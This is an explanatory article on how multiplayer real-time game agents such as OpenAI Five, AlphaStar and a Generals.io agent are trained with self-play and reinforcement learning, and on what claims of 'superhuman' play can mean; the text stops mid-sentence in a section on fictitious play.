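# Training and robustness of superhuman agents in multiplayer real-time games

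## Real-time games, self-play and what "superhuman" can mean

In real-time strategy video games, all players act at once while a clock runs, instead of taking turns. Since the late 2010s, several research groups have built agents (programs that observe a game and choose actions in it) that beat leading human players. They trained these agents mostly by having them play against copies of themselves. The best known are OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built for Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which Google's DeepMind built for StarCraft II. In 2026, researchers in Prague added an agent for Generals.io, a much smaller browser game.

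OpenAI and the Prague group both call their results superhuman. The word can mean that an agent outranks every human on a public ladder, that it wins matches against the best players, or that nobody can find a way to beat it reliably. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

### Three games and what makes them hard

In Dota 2, two teams of five play each other on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities and gathers gold to make that hero stronger. A team wins by destroying the "ancient", a building in the enemy base, usually after about 45 minutes.

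StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), sends workers to collect resources, and builds a base and an army that can grow to hundreds of units. A player who loses every building loses the game.

Generals.io is a simplified real-time strategy game played on a grid of at most 23 by 23 cells. Each player starts with a "general", a home cell that produces soldiers, and spreads out from it to claim territory that produces more. A player wins by moving a large enough army onto the opponent's general.

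Chess players see the whole board and know their opponent's last move before they choose their own. In Generals.io, a turn lasts half a second and both moves take effect together, so each player chooses without knowing the other's move. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) counts this as a separate source of hidden information. The "fog of war" hides more, since players see only the parts of the map near their own units or territory. They have to infer the rest from indirect evidence. For example, a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and total army, and an opponent whose land stops growing may be massing troops out of sight.

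The games are also long. OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, making about 20,000 decisions a game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares this with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. A bad decision in the fifth minute may cause a loss in the fortieth, and the final result does not show which of the 20,000 decisions was at fault.

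Dota 2 and StarCraft II also offer far more options at each step than chess or Go. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250. In Dota 2, OpenAI Five chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the figure for StarCraft II at about 10^26. The number is so large because a single action combines several choices: what kind of order to give, which subset of the player's units should carry it out, where to aim it, and when to look at the game again.

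Other games share some of these difficulties. Poker, for example, has hidden cards but short hands, while Go games are long and fully visible to both players. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared eight games and found that only the real-time ones combined hidden information, long games, a need for cooperation (between teammates or between one player's units) and strategy cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

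### Policies, rewards and self-play

A policy is a function that turns an agent's observations so far into probabilities over its next actions. In all three agents, the policy is a neural network, a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI Five has about 159 million parameters and the Generals.io agent has about 15 million. To play, the program feeds the latest observation into the network, draws an action from the resulting probabilities, and repeats until the game ends.

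The reward is the score that training is meant to increase. In Generals.io, the only rewards are +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. OpenAI Five also received shaped reward, which gives extra points for intermediate events such as collecting resources. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the parameters by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward than expected more probable.

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, so small improvements lead to extra wins, and the difficulty rises as the agent improves. An early version of OpenAI's Dota 2 agent started from random parameters and played the equivalent of 180 years of games a day (OpenAI, 2018). In the first games, its heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours they were collecting gold and fighting over the middle of the map, and after several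 days they consistently used basic human strategies. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, then trained against other agents.

In self-play, a learner practises only against its copies, so it has no occasion to learn to counter a strategy that none of them tries. Game theory has a measure of how much the learner can lose through this weakness.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

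In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other side loses. The best response to a policy is the policy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

For two players in a zero-sum game these ideas fit together unusually well. Write v(p, q) for the first player's average score when that player uses policy p and the opponent uses q. The minimax theorem states that

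max over p of [ min over q of v(p, q) ] = min over q of [ max over p of v(p, q) ] = V

On the left side of the equation, the first player picks a policy and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply; the right side reverses the order. The two sides are equal if players may randomise, so picking first is no disadvantage. The value of the game, V, is the first player's average payoff when both players play perfectly. The first player could publish an equilibrium policy in full and still average at least V against any opponent.

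Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. In the notation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, slightly simplified, it is

exploitability of p = V − v(p, b(p))

where b(p) is the best response to p. When the game treats both players alike, V is zero, and exploitability is simply what the best response wins per game.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock averages 0 against the same player, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. No mixture of the three can do better than the best of them, so always playing paper is a best response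 and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

If the same player faces someone who chooses uniformly at random, the average score is zero however many games they play, so the results don't reveal the player's weakness. The uniform player is at equilibrium, with zero exploitability, but gains nothing from an opponent who favors rock, because an equilibrium policy protects its user from being exploited and doesn't necessarily punish an opponent's mistakes.

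Computing exploitability exactly requires searching the whole tree of possible games for the best response. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points, and intractable for Go, which has around 10^170. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released exact calculations for five benchmark games considered large in this line of work. Such methods are far from feasible for StarCraft II, which has 10^26 options at a single step.

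Researchers can freeze an agent's parameters and train a second program to beat it. The second program's winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Consistent wins show that the agent has a real weakness, but a failure to win doesn't show that it has none, because the search may have been too weak to find one.

Exploitability is also a poor measure of general skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable, though the first is the better player. They suggest also considering how much training it takes to learn the exploit.

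### More than two players

The equilibrium guarantee weakens once a game has more than two independent players. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a vote among three people, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. If all agree, nobody scores; otherwise the two in the majority get half a point each and the third player loses a point. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. A player who always chooses 0 is therefore following an equilibrium policy, but loses a point every game against two opponents who always choose 1. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because all its equilibria give the same value.

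Dota 2 falls between the two cases. It has two opposing sides, and Ge and colleagues think it can mostly be treated as a two-player game. But each side has five players, and Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone. As *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out, a team can therefore be in equilibrium even though two of its members would do better by changing strategy together. Treating each team as one player, with a coordinator who plans for all its members, removes this problem. Without a coordinator, finding an equilibrium is also harder. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that the task is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

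OpenAI Five comes fairly close to having a coordinator, because five copies of one network, with nearly identical observations, control its five heroes. The two-player theory applies more directly to AlphaStar and the Generals.io agent, which both play one-on-one. Generals.io also has team and free-for-all modes, but Straka and colleagues trained their agent only for one-on-one games.

### Three claims in one word

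The rating claim places an agent above every human on a ladder, a public ranking that changes with each game. Most ladders descend from the Elo system, which gives each player a single number r and predicts results from differences:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

A player with a 200-point Elo lead is expected to score about 76%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. StarCraft II's MMR and the OpenSkill ratings on the Generals.io ladder also estimate skill from game results.

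A single rating per player can accurately describe only games in which beating strong players implies beating weak ones. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when strategies form cycles, the ratings depend on who plays whom. Top place on a ladder therefore depends partly on which opponents a player faced. Suppose A beats B in 75% of games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. If A and C never meet, Elo settles with A about 191 points above B and B about 191 above C. It then predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten, though A would actually win only one game in four. If all three pairs meet equally often, all three players end up with the same rating.

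The match claim is that an agent beats the best human players when it plays them. This is close to ordinary usage. Facebook AI, explaining the aims of its poker program Pluribus, said "superhuman" commonly means that a program defeats humans, including elite professionals, in the long run. How much a win shows depends on the terms of the match, and Vinyals and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for real-time games between people and computers.

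The robustness claim is that no strategy, human or machine, reliably beats the agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means the agent's exploitability is close to zero.

A top rating or a match victory does not imply robustness, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose everyone on a ladder plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. A newcomer who always plays rock gains an average of 0.25 points a game against each of them. The newcomer rises to the top of the ladder and wins any sufficiently long match against any rival on it, but would lose every game to an opponent who always plays paper. Robustness does not imply either one, since a player who chooses uniformly at random cannot be exploited but never rises above the others.

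Such gaps can persist even in very strong players, as they did in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. Robustness therefore cannot be inferred from playing strength alone. Go is turn-based and has no hidden information, so the result does not establish that OpenAI Five or AlphaStar has a comparable weakness.

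The developers of the real-time agents were fairly careful about what they claimed. OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in a best-of-three match in April 2019, but Berner and colleagues wrote that one such win does not prove a broad understanding of what human players can come up with. OpenAI then opened the agent to the public for four days to find out whether creative play could beat it consistently. AlphaStar played on StarCraft II's official ladder under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions do not directly measure how it would perform against opponents who played it repeatedly. Straka and colleagues use four criteria for superhuman play: first place in the official standings, first place when they recomputed the ratings, a winning record against every rating band, and winning records against the two strongest humans. All four criteria concern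 ratings or match results, and none involves games against an opponent trained to find the agent's weaknesses.

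## How a single agent learns to play

An agent trained through self-play needs a learning rule that uses the record of its games to make small changes to its network's parameters. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both use actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value function together. The policy chooses actions, and the value function predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onwards. Because the result of a game shows only who won, the training program uses these predictions to judge each action.

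### From observation to action

Each of OpenAI Five's heroes receives about 16,000 numbers at every timestep, which lasts four frames or 0.133 seconds. The numbers describe up to 189 units on the map, along with items, abilities and nearby terrain. The program reads them from the game's software interface instead of the screen. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and drawing the screen in every training game would have multiplied the computation needed.

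A single long short-term memory (LSTM) layer holds 84% of the network's parameters. It carries a set of numbers from one timestep to the next, and this memory lets the agent take account of things it can no longer see, such as an enemy that walked out of sight a minute ago. The five copies that control the heroes have the same parameters, but each keeps its own memory and receives an extra input that indicates which hero it controls. Each copy computes both the action probabilities and the value estimate from its LSTM state.

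An action consists of a main command, such as "move" or "attack", and up to three details: which unit to target, which of 81 nearby points to aim at, and on which of the next four frames to act. Hand-written scripts handle buying items, choosing which abilities to improve, steering the courier that carries items to the heroes, and deciding which items a hero keeps ready for use. OpenAI gave the network control of more decisions as the project went on, but saw no reason to remove the remaining scripts once the agent was beating the best human players. *Pluto*, a program still in beta release that plays the older game StarCraft: Brood War, has no scripted play.

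### Estimating the advantage of an action

The training program has to decide how much a later reward should count. It multiplies a reward that arrives k timesteps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. The value function therefore predicts the sum

r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

where r_t is the reward at timestep t. Berner and colleagues describe the discount by its horizon,

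H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a timestep in seconds. A γ of about 0.9993 gives a horizon of roughly 180 seconds. A reward three minutes away then counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward ten minutes away for less than 4%. OpenAI Five's horizon grew from one minute to 14 minutes over the course of training. In a separate experiment, the researchers took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against its starting version rose up to the longest horizons they tried, between six and twelve minutes, though with diminishing returns.

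Suppose the network puts the value of a situation at 2.0. The hero attacks, earns a reward of 0.1, and reaches a situation that the network values at 2.3. Since γ is close to 1, the timestep went about 0.4 better than predicted. In symbols, this prediction error is

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

where s_t stands for everything the agent has observed up to timestep t and V is the value function.

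A single prediction error is a poor guide to whether the attack was a good idea, because V may be wrong and the consequences may take a few seconds to appear. OpenAI Five therefore uses generalized advantage estimation, which adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

The result, Â_t, estimates the advantage of the action at timestep t, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in that situation. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the discounted reward the agent collected minus V's prediction at timestep t. This estimate is very noisy because it depends on everything that happened after the action. At λ = 0, only the first error counts, which reduces the noise but relies entirely on V being right.

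OpenAI Five uses λ = 0.95, so the weights fade over about 20 timesteps, or less than three seconds of play, which is far shorter than the horizon. Gathering gold that will help a hero win a fight ten minutes later gets credit only if the value function soon gives the richer position a higher value. The agent's ability to plan over minutes therefore depends heavily on the quality of its value function.

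### The clipped update

Once the program has an advantage for each action, it computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase some objective. The simplest objective weights each action's log-probability by its advantage. This works for one small step. After that, the data no longer match the current policy, and further steps on the same data can change the policy so much that it plays far worse.

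Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed an objective that removes the incentive for such large changes. Their method, usually shortened to PPO, maximises

L(θ) = average over t of min[ ρ_t(θ) Â_t , clip(ρ_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ]

where

ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Here θ is the set of parameters being updated, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy with those parameters assigns to action a_t after observations s_t. The denominator, π_old(a_t | s_t), is the probability of the same action under the policy that played the game. Their ratio ρ_t(θ) is 1 before any update, and 1.5 if the action has become 50% more likely. The function clip(x, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) returns x if it lies between the two limits and otherwise returns the nearer limit. ε sets the width of that range, and OpenAI Five uses 0.2. The average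 is over all timesteps in a batch.

If an action had a probability of 10% and an advantage of +1, raising its probability to 12% raises the ratio of new to old probability to 1.2 and the action's term in the objective from 1 to 1.2. Raising the probability further doesn't increase the term, because the objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, and the clipped term stays at 1.2. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability to 8% improves the term from −1 to −0.8, and lowering it further has no effect on the term.

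The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. All actions share the same parameters, so an update that favors one action can also make a bad one more likely. If the action with advantage −1 has risen from 10% to 15%, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum keeps −1.5, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down. Clipping limits only what an update can gain from a large change, so ratios can still end up outside the range.

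PPO's complete objective has two more terms. One trains the value function V along with the policy by penalising V's squared error. The other rewards entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, so that the agent does not settle on one way of playing too soon. In Berner and colleagues' early-training experiments, an entropy weight of 0.01 worked best. Higher weights made play too random, and a weight of zero slowed learning but did not stop it.

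The evidence for clipping comes from much simpler tasks than Dota 2. Schulman and colleagues compared several versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best alternative, which penalised differences between the new and old policies, averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the agent much worse than random. OpenAI chose PPO for Dota 2 without a full comparison. The team considered several kinds of algorithm early in the project, and PPO was the first to show progress. PPO remains a common starting point. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same objective and proposes a replacement for its clipping.

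### Running the loop for ten months

A game of Dota 2 took up to two hours in OpenAI's training system, which ran games at about half speed so that each machine could handle more in parallel. At first the machines played each game to the end before sending the data. By the time the data arrived, they could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps old, and Berner and colleagues found that the resulting updates were often useless or destructive.

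In the final system, the machines running the games send each stretch of 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of play, to a separate group of processors as soon as it is complete. These processors cut the stretches into samples of 16 timesteps, draw samples at random, compute gradients from them and average the gradients across the group. At the system's peak, one batch held 2,949,120 timesteps, about four and a half days of play. The processors publish a new version of the parameters after every 32 gradient steps. The game machines load new parameters about once a minute, so the policy changes many times within a single game. In 80% of games both teams use the newest version, and in the rest one team uses an older one.

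In smaller-scale experiments, training slowed significantly when the data lagged about eight versions behind, a delay of only a few minutes. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it about eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. This is striking because PPO's inventors presented the ability to make several passes over the same data as one of its main advantages. Repetition may not be the only cause, since the researchers increased reuse by running fewer games at once, which also made the data less varied.

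Larger batches helped, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the batch eightfold, from about 123,000 to 983,000 timesteps, made early training about 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI accepted using more computing power to save time. OpenAI Five's run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 and included 180 days of actual training. Up to the match against the world champions, its gradient computations took about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. Gradient computation accounted for only about 30% of the cost, and choosing actions and running the games each accounted for a similar share.

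### Surgery

During those ten months, Valve, the maker of Dota 2, released new versions of the game with different items, abilities and maps, and OpenAI kept adding inputs and actions to its own system. Such changes can alter the size of the network's layers, so the old parameters no longer fit. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so OpenAI developed techniques it called surgery, which transfer the parameters to a new network that plays just as well as the old one.

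When the network itself changes but the game does not, the aim is that for every observation o,

π_new(o) = π_old(o)

Suppose OpenAI gives the agent a new input, the time until certain creatures appear. The next layer multiplies each of its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Berner and colleagues set the weights on the new input to zero, so at first the agent plays exactly as before. If the input is useful, later gradient steps move the weights away from zero.

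Widening the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units was harder, because its output feeds back into itself. If every new weight were zero, the new units would all behave identically and training could never make them differ. Ordinary random values would disrupt play, so the team used the largest random values that did not noticeably weaken the agent, which were very small. This change, made in August 2018, increased the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million.

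OpenAI had to phase in changes to what the agent could do. When it first let the network control buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero, the network used it worse than the old script had. The agent then began adapting the rest of its strategy to games where both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill fell. OpenAI then introduced such changes in a small share of training games, increased the share slowly, and started over at a slower pace if the agent's rating dropped. It also had to convert the stored older versions of the agent in the same way as the current one, since they still served as opponents.

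OpenAI carried out more than twenty surgeries. One of them moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match against the world champions, far too late to train a new agent from scratch.

To measure how much training surgery had saved, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and network. Rerun took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original computation, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts of this length would have taken 40 months, though the team would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. They also concluded that surgery had left OpenAI Five weaker than an agent trained from scratch could be. The comparison does not isolate surgery as the cause, because OpenAI Five had also gone through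 months of experimental settings, some of them bad, while Rerun used a simplified schedule based on what the team had learned.

### AlphaStar's learning rule

AlphaStar follows the same cycle of play, evaluation and update, but StarCraft II's roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step make every part of it harder. No network can list a probability for each of them. AlphaStar instead chooses an action part by part, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. It picks the type of action first, then how long to wait before the next observation, whether to queue the order, which units should carry it out, and where to aim it. The probability of the complete action is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

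π(action) = π(type) × π(delay | type) × π(queue | type, delay) × …

The size of the action set also makes it harder to learn from older data. AlphaStar's training program stores recorded play and uses it twice, but the policy has changed by then. A standard remedy is to weight each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, a ratio also used in PPO. V-trace, which AlphaStar uses to train its policy, caps these ratios so that no single action can dominate an update.

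To judge an action by results several steps later, V-trace multiplies the ratios of the steps in between. Each ratio is capped at 1, so the product cannot grow. Ten steps with a ratio of 0.8 each leave a weight of about 0.11, so the later results hardly count. In StarCraft II this happens even when the policy's play has barely changed, because many different actions have nearly the same effect. For example, the policy may shift probability between two orders that send an army to neighboring points on the map, for no strategic reason. To limit the problem, Vinyals and colleagues treat the action type, the delay and the remaining parts as independent when they compute the correction, and update them separately.

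For the value function, they drop the correction and use TD(λ), which trains V towards a weighted mixture of targets. Some targets combine the reward over a few steps with a later value estimate, and others cover more steps. Targets that cover more steps get less weight, as in OpenAI Five's advantage estimate. Without the correction, the targets partly reflect how well older policies would have done, but they pass information back from later in the game much more effectively.

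AlphaStar also has a second update for its policy, which the researchers call the upgoing policy update (UPGO). For each action it computes a special return G_t, leaving out here the inputs for a human strategy:

G_t = r_t + G_(t+1) if the agent's next action was at least as good as V predicted

G_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) otherwise

It then changes the parameters in the direction

min(ρ_t, 1) × (G_t − V(s_t)) × ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

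where ρ_t is the ratio of new to old probability and the last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. To decide whether the next action was good enough, the program checks whether its immediate reward plus the value of the following situation is at least as high as the value before the action.

If an agent prepares a strong attack, then wastes it by leaving its army idle and loses, an ordinary return counts the defeat against the preparation. UPGO uses the recorded game only up to the first action that turns out worse than expected, then uses the value function's estimate of the usual outcome from that point. The preparation can therefore receive credit even though the agent lost.

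During training, AlphaStar's value function receives the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own, which OpenAI Five's did not. If a hidden army is about to arrive, a value function without this information would still predict a good result, and the sudden loss would count against whatever the agent had just done. With this information, the value function already predicts a poor result, so the advantage estimate reflects the agent's action more accurately. The policy never receives the opponent's observations, and the agent does not need its value function to choose actions in real matches, so this training method does not let it see hidden units when it plays people.

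To measure these components, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed set of ten opponents on one map, with both sides playing the Protoss race. With V-trace alone, the agents won 49% of their games on average. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. Removing the opponent's observations from the complete rule lowered the figure to 22%, the largest of the three effects. Berner and colleagues called the use of these observations promising for Dota 2. The gains may differ in size in other settings, and the gain from UPGO was measured only with TD(λ) in place.

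### Why random exploration is not enough

A learning rule can strengthen a good action only after the agent has tried it. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To switch to aircraft, it must take thousands of well-chosen steps, first constructing the right buildings in the right order and then skillfully controlling units it has never used. Almost every random attempt will stop partway and lose, so the agent learns to avoid aircraft. An entropy bonus makes individual choices more random, but random choices are very unlikely to produce a coherent new strategy.

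OpenAI Five's developers dealt with part of this problem by varying the training games. Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, was too strong for the early agents, which would have learned never to go near it. OpenAI gave it a random amount of health in each game, so that agents sometimes met one they could kill and could learn the value of killing it. OpenAI also randomised the heroes on each team, their starting strength and the items they bought. All five heroes tended to move together along one path, so OpenAI assigned them to different areas at random and penalised them for leaving. A later test showed little benefit from these assignments.

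### Learning from human games

In the imitation stage, AlphaStar's developers trained a network for each race to predict the human player's next action from the game so far, using 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-against-Protoss games, this raised the network's win rate against the strongest built-in opponent in the test from 87% to 96%. Imitation alone produced agents that ranked above about 84% of human players on the official ladder.

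Human data continued to shape AlphaStar after reinforcement learning began. The researchers extracted a summary called z from each recorded game, containing the player's build order (the first 20 units and buildings) and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. During training, a main agent often receives a z from a randomly chosen human game and earns extra reward for following it. The build-order reward depends on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's order into the human one. The reward for the list depends on how many entries differ. Each reward is active only a quarter of the time and has its own value function.

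An agent that receives a summary z built around aircraft has a reason to keep using them while it is still bad at it. The agent can also play without z and choose its own strategy, because the researchers blanked out the summary in 10% of the imitation training. AlphaStar played its official ladder games this way.

The objective also penalises the agent when its action probabilities drift from those of the imitation network. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The agent can still learn new strategies, but they have to win often enough to outweigh the penalty.

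Vinyals and colleagues tested the contribution of each use of human data. They rated the resulting agents on an Elo scale on which a program that never acts scores 0:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from imitation | 1,400 |
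| The same, with the human strategy summary z as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data scored below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418. When the agent first learned by imitating humans, reinforcement learning added only 84 points, and a penalty for straying from human play added another 380. Human data thus seem to have helped at least as much by guiding the agent throughout training as by giving it a competent start.

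The experiment is weaker evidence that StarCraft II cannot be learned without human games. It used one map and one race, stopped after 10^10 steps, and left out the specialized opponents of the full training system. The test opponents had also started by imitating humans or followed human strategies, so the ratings measure success against broadly human-like play and favor agents with experience of it.

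Imitation also narrows what an agent tries. AlphaStar's interface let it select groups of units across the map more flexibly than a person can, and aim more precisely at places outside its camera view. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it did not appear to exploit these abilities, because it started by imitating human play. This made matches with people fairer, but the same tendency could keep an agent from finding strong strategies that no human uses. Imitation also requires a large archive of games, and someone who knows the game well enough to decide what a summary such as z should contain.

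### Shaped rewards and team spirit

OpenAI Five trained without imitating human games, although the random variations in its item purchases drew on records of what people buy. Shaped reward helped it most. Each hero receives 5 points when its team wins, 0.006 for each unit of gold it gains and 0.002 for each unit of experience, and loses 1 point when it dies. Destroying a tower earns every hero on the team between 2.25 and 4.5 points, and destroying a barracks earns 6.

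Two adjustments keep these payments in proportion. The program subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's own, so that one team's gain is always the other's loss. Heroes also become much more powerful as a game goes on and collect rewards faster, which could lead the agent to neglect the opening. OpenAI therefore multiplies every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(minutes played / 10)

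After 20 minutes a barracks is worth about 2.2 points, less than half as much as victory.

With five heroes, the program must also decide who gets the reward. If a hero earns points for its own actions only, it may refuse to make sacrifices for the team. If all five share everything, each receives rewards for things it had no part in, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. OpenAI controlled the balance with a weight τ, which it called team spirit:

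final reward of a hero = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 points and each of the others receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI Five's training raised τ from 0.3 to 1 so that heroes could first learn to fight and gather gold for themselves. Tests of early training supported the low start. Complete selfishness (τ = 0) worked best at the beginning, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it.

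To test whether this extra reward was necessary, Berner and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which agents received reward only for winning or losing. To their surprise, these agents learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. They reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, against about 105 for the program. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means an 80% win rate. The agents learned much more slowly than those with shaped reward, and remained far below the 254 of the version that beat the world champions. At least up to a moderate level, then, shaped reward sped up learning but was not necessary for it.

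The price is that the agent learns to collect points, and points are only an approximation to winning. A form of shaping exists that avoids this problem. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s) and pays the agent a bonus of

γ Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

The intermediate scores cancel over a whole game, so the bonuses do not change which policy is best. OpenAI based its rewards loosely on this idea, but they do not always cancel, so they may change which policy is best. For example, a hero that gains gold keeps the reward even if it later loses the gold.

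While investigating a failed surgery, an OpenAI team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original but earned about the same shaped reward, which the researchers believe is why training had never produced the improvement.

The weights also reflect the designers' opinions about how to play. OpenAI's team set them at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor adjustments later. Berner and colleagues think the weights probably influenced the agent's style, but they did not test this by training comparable agents with different weights.

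Designers can leave some of these choices to a search. In 2019 DeepMind reported human-level agents for Capture the Flag, a team mode of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. According to Vinyals and colleagues, several agents trained in competition with one another while their internal rewards evolved. In such a process, reward settings that lead to more wins survive and spread with small variations, so designers don't have to guess the right weights, but they do have to train a whole population of agents. Straka and colleagues later trained an agent for Generals.io, a much smaller game, without imitation, shaped rewards or a population.

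## Choosing opponents from past versions

A learning rule such as PPO raises an agent's score against the opponents it meets in training. An agent that plays only its current self can improve against that opponent at every step and still return to the strategy it started with. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar therefore also trained against frozen copies of agents saved earlier in training.

### Going round a strategy cycle

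An agent learning rock-paper-scissors might start by always playing rock. In each round of training, it plays against a copy of itself until it finds the best response. The copy then switches to that response.

| Round | Opponent plays | Agent learns | Result against the version two rounds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | – |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | Loses to rock |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Loses to paper |
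| 4 | Rock | Paper | Loses to scissors |

After three rounds the agent is back at rock, and its exploitability has stayed at 1, the maximum. A researcher who tracked only the win rate against the previous version would see steady success, because every version beats the one before it in every game.

The problem remains even though real agents change in small steps. According to Rudolph and colleagues, policy gradient methods in such games generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically with plain self-play.

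In a neural network, forgetting causes the cycle. A StarCraft agent may learn to stop an early attack so well that its copies stop using the attack. Training games then no longer reward the defence. Because the same parameters control everything else the agent does, updates made for other reasons can weaken the defence until the early attack works again. Berner and colleagues call this "strategy collapse", in which an agent that needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor loses the ability to handle a wide range of opponents.

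### Fictitious play

In 1951, George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. The opponent's earlier strategies therefore still influence the choice.

In rock-paper-scissors, each player can keep a running total of what each move would have earned against the opponent's past moves. If both start with rock, the totals are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors, so both switch to paper. After one round of paper, the totals are −1, 1 and 0. A player who looked only at the last move would now choose scissors, but paper is still ahead because the total includes the opening rock. Scissors takes the lead only after three rounds of paper. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the whole sequence: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks,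 nine papers and so on, with ties going to rock first and then to paper.

The players still go round the cycle, but the record grows much faster than the runs do, so each run shifts the average less. After 9 rounds the average is 11% rock, 33% paper and 56% scissors, and a best response wins 0.22 points a game against it. After 900 rounds the shares are 31%, 33% and 36%, and a best response wins 0.022. At these points in the sequence, the exploitability of the average after t rounds is

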